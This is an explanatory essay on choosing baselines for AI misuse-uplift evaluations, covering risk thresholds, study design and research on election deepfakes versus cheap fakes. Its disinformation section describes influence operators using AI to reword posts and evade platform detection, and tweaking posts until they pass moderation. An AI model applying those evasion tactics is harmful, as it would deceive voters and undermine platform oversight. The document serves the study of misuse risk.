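# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when estimating AI misuse uplift

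## What uplift means and why the baseline decides it

Misuse uplift is how much access to an AI model changes what a person can do or the harm they can cause. Developers, governments and outside researchers use the term in AI safety testing, where they try to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network, run a fraud or mislead voters. That person can already use search engines, textbooks, software, paid helpers and earlier AI models. An uplift estimate therefore compares a situation with the model to one without it, called the baseline. Changing the baseline changes the estimate, even if the model stays the same.

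The same comparison can be made for harm as well as ability. Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources, and marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, but a comparison can still be meaningful when both of its sides are uncertain.

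The word "uplift" implies improvement, but a model can leave people no better off or mislead them, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". Some researchers use "baseline" to mean a participant's score before an experiment starts, but that score is no substitute for a comparison with people who lack the model.

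### Why nobody can observe the baseline directly

Suppose someone uses a model for a month and completes a difficult task. There is no way to observe whether the same person would have completed it that month without the model. Having them try again without it doesn't answer the question, because they would start with everything they learned the first time. Researchers therefore have to get the outcome without the model, which statisticians call the counterfactual, from another source.

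The baseline usually comes from other people. In a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with the model or, as a control group, without it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the control group's success rate estimates how the others would have done without the model. This estimate applies only to the group as a whole. A gain of ten percentage points could mean that ten people in a hundred succeeded because of the model and nobody failed because of it. It could also mean that fifteen succeeded because of the model and five failed who would have succeeded without it.

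Real attackers do not volunteer for uplift studies. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who had run or were running such studies, and heard that research on malicious actors has to rely on students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's. The control group therefore shows what these stand-ins achieve with the resources the researchers allow them. Researchers must judge separately what resources a real attacker would have, and randomisation does not test that judgement.

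When analysts can't run an experiment, they estimate the baseline from the past. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into parameters and first estimates each one for an attacker without a language model. These estimates come from base rates (how often such events have happened), case studies, incident reports, and experts who review each scenario. Analysts then estimate what a model would add. A baseline built this way depends on the historical record, which contains far more cases of common cybercrime than of the gravest attacks.

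### One model, three answers

In a hypothetical example, 30% of people who use a new model complete a task that matters for causing harm. Among comparable people, 5% complete it with no help, 20% with the internet, and 28% with an older AI model that is already public.

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Success with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5% | 30% | 25 percentage points | 6 |
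| The internet | 20% | 30% | 10 percentage points | 1.5 |
| An older public model | 28% | 30% | 2 percentage points | about 1.07 |

A developer could announce that the model multiplies success by six, or that it adds two percentage points, and both statements would be true.

Differences and ratios can also mislead. Rises from 28% to 30% and from 1% to 3% both add two points, so the difference doesn't show that the second made a rare outcome three times as common. A ratio doesn't show how many successes were added. A rise from 1 to 6 successes per 10,000 attempts is sixfold, as is a rise from 5% to 30%, but the first adds 5 successes per 10,000 attempts and the second adds 2,500. The control group's success rate also limits how large the ratio can be. If half the group succeeds, no model can more than double the rate. Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. When the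 success rate goes from 90% to 99%, successes rise by 10% while failures fall by 90%.

For decisions about harm, the difference between the two groups' success rates is usually a better guide than their ratio, because it converts directly into extra events. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating any increase in risk in absolute rather than relative terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. "Absolute" here means that the increase is given as a number of deaths instead of a percentage change; it is still a marginal risk. Reporting both groups' success rates is safest, because readers can then work out either figure.

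Published studies do not follow one convention. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates experiments on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. One entry gives ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another gives a ratio of 4.16 for the accuracy of novices (participants with little or no training in the task). A third reports no significant difference. Ranking these results by size would be a mistake without knowing what each control group had and how well it scored.

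Ratios are especially sensitive to chance in small studies. If the invented example had 40 people in each group, the 5% who succeeded without help would be two people. One more success in that group would lower the ratio from 6 to 4, and one fewer would raise it to 12. The difference between the groups would only vary from 22.5 to 27.5 percentage points.

The baseline also determines how large a study has to be. For a pass-or-fail task, under the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a study needs about 35 people per group to detect a difference between success rates of 5% and 30%, about 290 per group for 20% and 30%, and about 8,000 per group for 28% and 30%. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and the largest had nearly 5,000. None was large enough to detect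 that two-point difference reliably. A finding of "no significant uplift" against a strong baseline may therefore reflect the study's size more than the model's effect.

### The baselines in use

At least seven baselines appear in studies and company policies, and each one answers a different question.

| Baseline | What the comparison tells a reader |
|---|---|
| No help | What a person can do with the model but not alone |
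| The internet | What the model adds to searching and reading |
| Ready-made tools | What the model adds to software that attackers already use |
| Hired people | Whether the model can stand in for human expertise |
| A past date | How far risk has moved since then |
| The developer's previous model | What this release changes |
| A competitor's model | What changes if this developer acts and others do not |

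Control groups in safety research most often use the internet, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. Researchers also use the internet as a baseline when they grade a model's answers directly. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 language models on requests for help with fraud, and judged that most answers created no more risk than a basic internet search would.

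In cybersecurity, the natural baseline is conventional software. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses this baseline in its definition of marginal risk, which covers only the threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods. The baseline can also be human help, and Paskov and colleagues heard of studies that gave the control group access to experts. Another option is the developer's previous model. Williams and colleagues cite UK AISI's test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version.

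These categories overlap, and official wording is often unclear about which one applies. One developer's threshold, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". Williams and colleagues, who found nearly the same phrase in Amazon's framework, think an older public AI model might count as a publicly available tool. In the invented example, counting it lowers the estimate from ten points to two. "The internet" is now just as ambiguous, because search engines build AI into their results, and a control group limited to searching may be getting help from AI.

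### What depends on the estimate

Developers use uplift estimates to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards against misuse it needs, such as refusals, filters or limits on access. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards creating known threats, relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk. Because the baseline is part of the threshold, changing it to other models on the market could leave a model with the same test results below the threshold and exempt from this requirement.

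An estimate can trigger action without being conclusive. OpenAI reported in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the launch as High and switched on the safeguards as a precaution.

The stakes are higher for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot withdraw it after release. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) framed the misuse risk of such models as marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still do not make those comparisons systematically.

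Regulation has begun to rely on the same evidence. Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under the Californian law and the EU's code of practice. That document uses the 2021 baseline again to define the middle of three risk tiers for CBRN threats. The tier below uses an undated baseline, "publicly available information or search engines". A model could fit both descriptions if it offered little beyond a current search engine with AI built in but a great deal beyond the tools of 2021.

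### Low marginal risk is compatible with high absolute risk

With the same invented figures, if 100 people attempted the task in a year, 28 would succeed using the older public model and 30 using the new one. The new model's marginal contribution is two successes, and withholding it would still leave 28. A developer asking whether its own release matters will look at those two, but a government asking whether the public is safe has to look at all 30. If both groups in an experiment succeeded nearly every time, uplift would be close to zero but the danger would be very great, and safeguards on the tested model would do little to reduce it.

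The success rate also leaves out how many people try. If an easier tool raised the number of attempts from 100 to 200, a 30% success rate would produce 60 successes, compared with 28 before. The harm would more than double, even though the uplift per attempt was only two points. Most experiments cannot detect this because the researchers decide how many people take part.

Small increases also add up. If each of five successive models raises the success rate by two percentage points over the one before, the rate climbs from 20% to 30%, while every developer truthfully reports a marginal risk of two points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this problem with baselines that include existing AI models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparison with every available model, because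 widely circulated models without sufficient safeguards can already help someone do significant harm.

Older industries deal with this by limiting absolute risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite American aviation guidance under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. European transport regulation, by contrast, uses a marginal test, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That rule is sensible for a new train when the trains already running are tolerably safe, but much weaker when nobody has established that the existing risk is acceptable. Frontier AI is in the second situation. As Ziosi and colleagues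 observe, its developers mostly set capability thresholds and seldom state how likely or how severe a harm they would accept.

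## What disinformation research shows about the cheapest alternative to AI

People can mislead voters cheaply without AI by cutting a word out of a speech, slowing a recording down, or posting old footage with a false caption. Researchers call the result a cheap fake, as opposed to a deepfake, which is realistic false or altered media made with AI. Both can serve the same purpose, so the cheap fake is a natural baseline for judging what a deepfake adds.

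Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe several cheap fakes from the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One slowed a speech by Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for US president, so that she seemed to slur her words. Another used stage actors to accuse her of a hit-and-run. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a clip of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win.

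### What the deepfakes would have cost without AI

Many commentators had predicted that AI would flood the 2024 elections with false media. To check, Kapoor and Narayanan took all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and sorted them by intent. They counted a fabricated clip of a candidate speaking as deceptive, but not parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a genuine question, or a campaign's open use of AI to translate a speech.

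Half the cases, 39, were not deceptive. In one, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read typed messages to voters. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, published in Tech Policy Press, similarly found that most of the political deepfakes in Purdue University's incident database were not meant to mislead anyone. A count of political deepfakes is therefore a poor measure of misuse, whatever the baseline.

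Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what it would have cost to make something similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases by hiring, for example, a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, the whole set would have cost less than $12,000.

In two well-known cases, people could have made similar content without AI. Donald Trump shared images, some of them fabricated, suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Someone with ordinary editing software could have added a slogan to an existing photograph of Swift, and a campaign could have handed out T-shirts at a rally and photographed the people wearing them. Two of the images Trump shared were real photographs of a supporter. In New Hampshire, a robocall in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote in the state's primary. The call played a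 fixed recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily.

These prices are the authors' own estimates. They show that a cheap substitute existed, but not that the same people would have used it. Someone who hires an impersonator to pose as the president has to find one, wait for the recording and trust a stranger to keep quiet. Voice-cloning software removes the need for an accomplice as well as the fee. The estimates also cover only one copy of each item, whereas part of AI's appeal is that each additional version costs almost nothing.

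The database is limited to uses that somebody noticed and attributed to AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many entries may be missing, but they point out that a German Marshall Fund list, which started earlier, has only 133. They also found one entry that was wrongly included, a video that *WIRED* had listed as AI-generated but that featured a hired actor.

### How common each kind is

In 2024, cheap fakes were far more common than deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, which found seven times as many cheap fakes as AI-generated items in its collection of misinformation about that year's US election. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

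Those figures are now two years old, and European data suggest the balance has shifted since. Every month, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) surveys a network of fact-checking organisations and reports what share of their articles dealt with content made or altered with AI. The share was 4% in EDMO's *Post-election disinformation suggests election rigging in June* (2024). It reached a record 20% in January 2026, according to EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026). It fell by three points the next month, though EDMO (2026) still described it as high. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) gives 15% for June 2026.

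| Month | Fact-checks | Fact-checks of AI content | AI share | Other fact-checks per AI one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1,750 | 67 | 4% | 25 |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% | 4 |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% | 5 |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% | 5.5 |

The other fact-checks include invented quotations and false written claims, so the last column is not a ratio of cheap fakes to deepfakes. Still, between June 2024 and June 2026 the number of fact-checks on AI content tripled, while all others fell from 1,683 to 1,151. If people who used to relabel old footage now generate new footage instead, some of the growth in AI fakes only replaces cheap fakes and adds no deception. Fact-checkers may also have shifted their attention to AI. The AI share varies a good deal from month to month. It was about 11% in May 2026, and EDMO thinks the rise in June probably came from a craze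 for AI-generated clips of football fans.

Replacement is plausible because the two kinds of fake often circulate together. EDMO listed the four false stories that circulated most widely in the EU in January 2026, and three of them consisted of images that were AI-generated or out of context. These three concerned Venezuelans celebrating the capture of Nicolás Maduro, protests against immigration agents in the United States, and protests in Iran. Some people posted AI-generated footage of the Iranian protests, while others presented real videos of incidents in Greece as footage from Iran.

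The founder of the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Lupa told Agência Brasil (2026) that the use of AI to manipulate content was no longer isolated.

Growth has been much steeper in American political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) found at least $19.7 million of spending on ads made or enhanced with AI by late May 2026, about 1% of all spending on congressional and gubernatorial races. By early September, the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 such ads and just under $80 million in spending. By October the total was more than $137 million, according to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026). Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) compares that with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle.

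The project considers its totals an undercount because it finds the ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing. But the totals may overstate deception. One ad that Xinhua describes showed a candidate hosting a party at which Iranian leaders attacked a Star of David with scimitars. Few viewers would mistake that for real footage, and without AI its makers would probably have run an ordinary attack ad. The project also doesn't count ads that mislead through conventional editing, so its figures don't provide a midterm ratio to compare with the seven to one of 2024.

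### What each kind does to the people who see it

Rare deepfakes could still matter if they did more damage per viewing, which a count does not measure. Several experiments have tested whether they do. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, ran one experiment with political cheap fakes and another with deepfakes, both built around a similar anti-immigration message meant to discredit its target. Participants found the deepfakes less credible than the cheap fakes, and neither kind of video more credible than the same disinformation in writing. Because the cheap fakes and the deepfakes were in separate experiments, differences between the clips or the participants may explain part of the gap.

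Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, put both kinds into one experiment. In spring 2023 they randomly assigned 802 Austrians to watch one of four versions of a clip of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission:

- the real clip with an accurate caption;
- the real clip with a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine;
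- a cheap fake with the same false caption, which added audio from her other interviews;
- a deepfake with the same false caption, in which she said that Christian refugees from Ukraine were particularly welcome.

The deepfake needed human help. A professional imitator recorded the voice, and an app altered von der Leyen's lips to match.

Viewers again found the deepfake less credible than the cheap fake, by 0.32 standard deviations, which researchers usually class as a small to moderate difference. Compared with the real clip, both fakes still strengthened viewers' belief that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees, the cheap fake by 0.44 standard deviations and the deepfake by 0.30. The difference between these two effects on belief could easily be due to chance.

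The experiment can't establish that the deepfake hurt von der Leyen more than the cheap fake did, though it seemed to on one measure. People who saw the deepfake rated her integrity at 3.54 out of 7 on average, against 4.06 among those who saw the real clip, and no other version produced a statistically significant drop. But the cheap fake's average was 3.75, which did not differ significantly from the deepfake's.

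A larger experiment found no such difference. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed fabricated evidence of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal to 2,085 people. The fake videos damaged the politician's reputation and reduced voting support whether they were cheapfakes or deepfakes, but text alone did not.

By contrast, Barari, Lucas and Munger found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that fake text deceived people about as often as deepfake video. They made their deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, and in autumn 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. Some participants scrolled through a news feed containing an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate in that year's Democratic presidential primary, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an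 impersonator. Others saw a conventional attack ad or no fake at all. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The deepfake did not lower opinions of Warren significantly more than the attack ad did.

A fake video that convinces 42% of viewers has zero uplift over the same story in writing, although it looks very effective when the baseline is a feed with no fake in it.

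Researchers have not settled whether fake video does more harm than fake text. Dan and Barari's team disagree, and the results of a study in Ireland fall somewhere between theirs. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that the deepfakes in the Irish study, made by an undergraduate, reduced people's willingness to vote for the politicians they targeted, though not consistently more than text did. None of these experiments shows a clear advantage for deepfakes over conventionally edited video.

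Deepfake technology has improved since 2020 and 2023, so older findings that deepfakes are less believable than cheap fakes may no longer hold. In a Utah Valley University study, described in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, almost 60% of people who saw a deepfake took it for real, and deepfakes scored as well as or better than real video on credibility. But even a perfect deepfake would look only about as authentic as a cheap fake already can, because cheap fakes often use the politician's real face and voice.

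Credibility is also an incomplete measure of harm. In a later study led by Hameleers, deepfakes lowered support for a politician even when viewers suspected the footage was fake. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* (Petrova, 2026) found that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. Dan found fact-checks more effective, and in some cases they removed the harm completely.

### Why cheaper content may change little

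*How persuasive are political cheapfakes* (2024) reports two experiments, with 874 and 733 participants, in which video cheap fakes were no more credible than false text or images. The videos did mislead people when other users appeared to endorse them. If approval from other people matters more than format, a disinformation campaign's success would depend more on who shares the material than on how it is produced.

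Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about whole campaigns. AI reduces the cost of making false content, but they see distribution as the bottleneck. They also argue that people look for information that fits what they already believe, so successful misinformation mostly reaches those who already agree with it. More of it then competes for the same partisans' attention and converts few others. They think this applies best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties are about equally able to reach voters.

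Suppose a disinformation campaign costs $100,000, of which $10,000 pays for content and $90,000 for accounts, advertising and people to spread it. If AI makes the content free, the campaign saves 10%. If the campaign spends that saving on distribution, its distribution budget rises from $90,000 to $100,000 and its reach grows by about 11% at most, assuming that reach rises in line with spending. Better or cheaper AI images cannot raise the saving above 10% unless distribution also becomes cheaper.

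The midterm ads are consistent with this. Political ad budgets go mainly to airtime and placement, so most of the $137 million probably bought distribution, which AI had not made cheaper. After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had not swayed voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. But an election has no control group. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and the Republican campaigns that made most of the AI ads might have lost just as badly with conventional ones.

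The calculation also assumes that content would still be 10% of the cost if the campaign bought as much as it wanted, and that AI doesn't change distribution costs. Before AI, varied content was expensive, so campaigns bought little of it. If the same campaign wanted separate material in ten languages at $10,000 each, content would cost $100,000 out of a total of $190,000, and making it free would save 53%. If AI made content free and also cut distribution costs by a third, the original $100,000 campaign would cost $60,000, a saving of 40%.

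### Where AI did help

Interviews conducted in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections suggest that both assumptions sometimes fail. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) spoke to 72 people for *Generative Propaganda*. The interviewees in Taiwan were fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others working against manipulation. Those in India also included influencers, political consultants and advertisers who produced political content themselves.

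The interviewees had expected deceptive deepfakes of candidates but saw relatively few. People worried most about photorealism, but cheap fakes could often provide that already. The researchers found larger gains from AI in language, format and evading detection.

AI's help was clearest with language. A consultant from northern India described using ChatGPT translations to work with local staff anywhere in the country. In Taiwan, defenders had long spotted foreign operations by their mistakes in converting simplified Chinese characters to the traditional ones used there, and AI now helps those operations avoid such mistakes. AI also let content farms, which build online audiences to earn advertising money or sell access to them, move from text into video.

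Evading detection directly affects the cost of distribution. An older way to make an opinion look popular is to post the same text from many accounts, which fact-checkers and platforms can recognise. Operators now use AI to reword the message for each post, a practice that Daepp and colleagues call AIPasta. An Indian influencer said that a human writer might not produce as much variety as ChatGPT, and that without variety people notice that somebody has paid for the posts. The paper cites an experiment in which people were more likely to see reworded posts than copied ones as a sign of real consensus. That result measures uplift over the method AI replaced, which a count of deepfakes cannot do. Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen told Xinhua about a similar weakness in content moderation, where someone can keep altering a post slightly until a version gets through.

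The operators in India still paid people to do the posting because labour there was cheap. Operators running the same campaign in a country with higher wages might automate that step too, so the cheapest alternative to AI can vary by country.

Daepp and colleagues also dispute that distribution holds back determined campaigns, because those with money can hire influencers, pay content farms or message voters directly. This is a good reason to doubt that distribution stops them, but it doesn't refute the arithmetic, since these campaigns still pay for their audience. The stronger objection is that AI can sometimes obtain the audience for nothing. In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated news stories by seven invented reporters in small and medium-sized outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).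 The operatives had used ChatGPT to create the reporters and write the copy, and legitimate outlets published it, so the operatives reached those outlets' readers without paying for them. A government could have hired fluent writers to do the same, so the uplift is the time and wages it saved. Nobody has published an estimate of those savings.

Prevalence counts can miss these uses because fact-checkers count only what they detect, and AI helped most with material that is hard to detect. A database that records a crude deepfake of a president may therefore miss a thousand reworded posts. Few of the defenders whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed were active on short-video platforms, most of which have no tool for tracing a clip back to its source. When Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots in 2026, most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even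 when the same chatbot had made them.

Both expense and the risk of being caught restrain people. Indian creators told the researchers that they feared arrest and defamation suits, and that being caught in a deception would ruin accounts they had spent years building. Many therefore made their use of AI obvious. Indian fact-checkers also saw fewer voice clones made with the software ElevenLabs after the company introduced a fee of $1 a month. The price itself may have mattered little, since the researchers attribute the drop to the payment details, which tied each user to a real identity.

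Fear of being identified deters a local consultant much more than an anonymous troll group or a foreign government. An estimate of uplift based on domestic campaigns could therefore be too low for foreign ones, which face fewer of these deterrents and gain more from AI translation. For chatbots that argue with voters one at a time, the alternative is a human persuader rather than an edited video.

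### Where the comparison fails

Four of the 78 cases in the *WIRED* database were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians. Kapoor and Narayanan excluded these from their conclusions about politics, because a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing and the harm falls on individual victims. A political cheap fake can rely on an audience that wants to believe it, but a scammer has to persuade someone to hand over money. Scammers often do this by showing a public figure recommending something they have never mentioned, and editing real footage is a poor way to produce that. Criminals have other alternatives to AI, including ready-made scripts. UK AISI found that most model answers about fraud added no more risk than a basic internet search, but this finding covered only the output of language models and doesn't show how much risk a fake video adds.

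Scammers also face different deterrents from people who make political deepfakes. Daepp and colleagues argue that using AI exposes scammers to no additional risk, because they are already breaking the law and have no public reputation to protect. Even an obvious fake can be useful to them, since it puts off sceptical people who would have wasted their time. The researchers use this difference to explain why scam advertisements and sexual deepfakes spread widely in both countries while political deepfakes stayed relatively rare.

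Nonconsensual sexual deepfakes differ most from the political case. They can harm the victim even if no one believes they are real, and a few viewers who know the victim may be enough, so distribution is a small part of the effort. Before AI, the main obstacle was the skill and time needed to alter a picture convincingly. If production accounts for 90% of the effort, instead of 10% as in the political campaign, removing it lets the same effort produce ten times as much instead of 11% more.

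## Defining the attacker's alternative and building a control group from it

Free content helps some attackers far more than others, so an evaluator has to describe a particular attacker before deciding what the control group may use. The evaluator must decide whose ability to test, what that person wants, what such people use now, which step holds them back, and what to measure. The order matters because each choice narrows the ones after it.

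### Who the attacker is and what they want

The alternative to a model depends on what the person can already do. A novice might turn to a search engine, and a professional to familiar software and colleagues. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a five-level scale of cyber attackers from the research organisation RAND, ranging from amateur hackers to the most capable states. The case for testing novices is that there are many of them and they have the most to learn. Experts start closer to success, so they may need only a small gain, which a study of novices could miss.

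Someone new to biology may still be experienced with chatbots, so evaluators need to specify both kinds of experience. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) quotes a specialist at an AI company who expects little uplift for a person who has never used generative AI, but thinks the same person might succeed after six months of learning. If an AI agent can do most of the work alone, the user's skill matters less, which is a reason to compare agents directly with people, as *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) does.

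The goal should be defined by the result the attacker wants, with the method left open. If the goal is to make a convincing fake video, the only alternatives are other ways of making fake videos. If it is to make voters believe that a candidate said something, a false caption is also an alternative. A narrow goal is easier to test and is sometimes the right one. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. It would compare a model with human experts if the worry is that the model could carry out whole attacks by itself, and with existing programs if the worry is one narrow function that those programs already perform.

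### What attackers use now and where they get stuck

Evaluators without evidence of what attackers currently do tend to assume that attackers think like them, an error Goldstein and Sastry call mirroring. In the 1980s, American government analysts worried that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into US networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

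AI companies can detect some misuse by monitoring their own users, and journalists, open-source investigators and incident databases report more. Goldstein and Sastry suggest recording who used a system, what for and how often. Like the deepfake databases, these sources include only misuse that somebody noticed.

When it is unclear what attackers currently use, it helps to know whether a baseline is likely to be too weak or too strong. UK AISI's fraud tests, which covered romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, compared models with a basic internet search. Some fraudsters have something better, such as ready-made scripts, but if a model's answers add nothing to a basic search, they probably add nothing to a stronger alternative either. Had the tests found that models helped more than a basic search, that would not have shown that they help fraudsters who have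 better resources. *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (MLex, 2026) reports that the tests left out AI agents, so the finding doesn't extend to fraudsters who use them.

A model's help matters most at the step where attempts usually fail. If a plan has three steps with success rates of 90%, 90% and 10%, about 8% of attempts will complete all three. Raising one of the easy steps to 99% lifts the overall rate to about 9%, while raising the hard step to 20% doubles it to about 16%.

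There is no standard way to identify the bottleneck. In a cyber framework described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Rodriguez and colleagues define it as any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. In biology, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the main barrier for an untrained person is often practical skill rather than knowledge. If so, a written test may measure help with the wrong step. They recommend dividing a laboratory task into segments that each participant attempts even after failing an earlier one. Otherwise, people who fail at the start provide no evidence about later steps, and one of those may become the bottleneck once a model removes the first.

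### What to measure

Success is the measure closest to harm, but it hardly distinguishes the groups when nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails. If everyone eventually succeeds, the groups may still differ in how long they take. Time also matters if a slow attacker would run out of money or get caught, but it can be hard to record. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found its timings unreliable for software developers who ran several AI agents at once.

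Cost is a useful measure when the attacker's alternative is to hire somebody, because it puts wages, tools and time on one scale. A single figure requires converting time, money and knowledge into the same unit, which is why *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mainly uses probabilities.

Measuring only the quality of AI output can miss a gain in scale. Goldstein and Sastry cite a field experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 American state legislators. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few per cent less often. AI therefore gave no uplift in replies per letter, but someone using it could have written far more letters.

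For very severe harms, the number of people who become capable may matter more than how well any one of them performs. If 10,000 people had the motive and opportunity, raising the success rate from 1% to 3% would increase the number who could succeed from 100 to 300. An experiment can't estimate how many people have the motive and opportunity, just as it can't estimate the number of attempts.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest choosing what to measure based on the description of the attacker. For an unskilled person working alone with few resources, they would record whether participants finish within a set time using limited supplies. If the attacker needs a certain quantity of something, they would measure how much participants produce.

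### Attackers who switch methods

Many experiments require both groups to do the same task in the same way. Real attackers can change their method, and a fixed comparison can then err in either direction. In this invented example, two methods lead to the same goal:

| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Method B | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
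| Free choice of method | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

A study of method B alone would overestimate the uplift at 50 points. An attacker who knew the options would not use method B without the model, so the gain is 10 points, the difference between the best option with the model and the best option without it. Comparing a deepfake with a laborious hand-made copy of the same video involves the same mistake if a false caption would have worked as well. A study of method A alone would underestimate the uplift at two points, because it leaves out attackers who would switch to method B once they had the model.

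People change what they attempt when they have AI. Some developers in METR's experiment said they chose different types of tasks when working with AI agents, to suit the agents' strengths.

Giving participants a goal and letting them choose the method would capture some of this switching. But novices may choose badly where an experienced attacker would know what works, and researchers can't ask volunteers to look for the best way to cause harm. One specialist whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that researchers have to restrict the routes in order to study anything at all, and that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. If the method must stay fixed, evaluators can ask experts in the field what the cheapest alternative would be and add a group that uses a harmless version of it. If they can't do that, they should limit their claim to the method tested.

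### Turning the alternative into a control condition

Paskov and colleagues give the fullest account of how researchers build control groups in practice. They approached 53 people and conducted 16 interviews in July and August 2025. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at American institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials. Six were mainly about biology, and seven aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse. Nine had been published and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three because of security or commercial restrictions.

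Some control groups in these studies had only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others had different software or human experts to consult. One interviewee noted that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A study of Copilot therefore measures its advantage over whatever tools the control group had, so readers need to know what those tools were.

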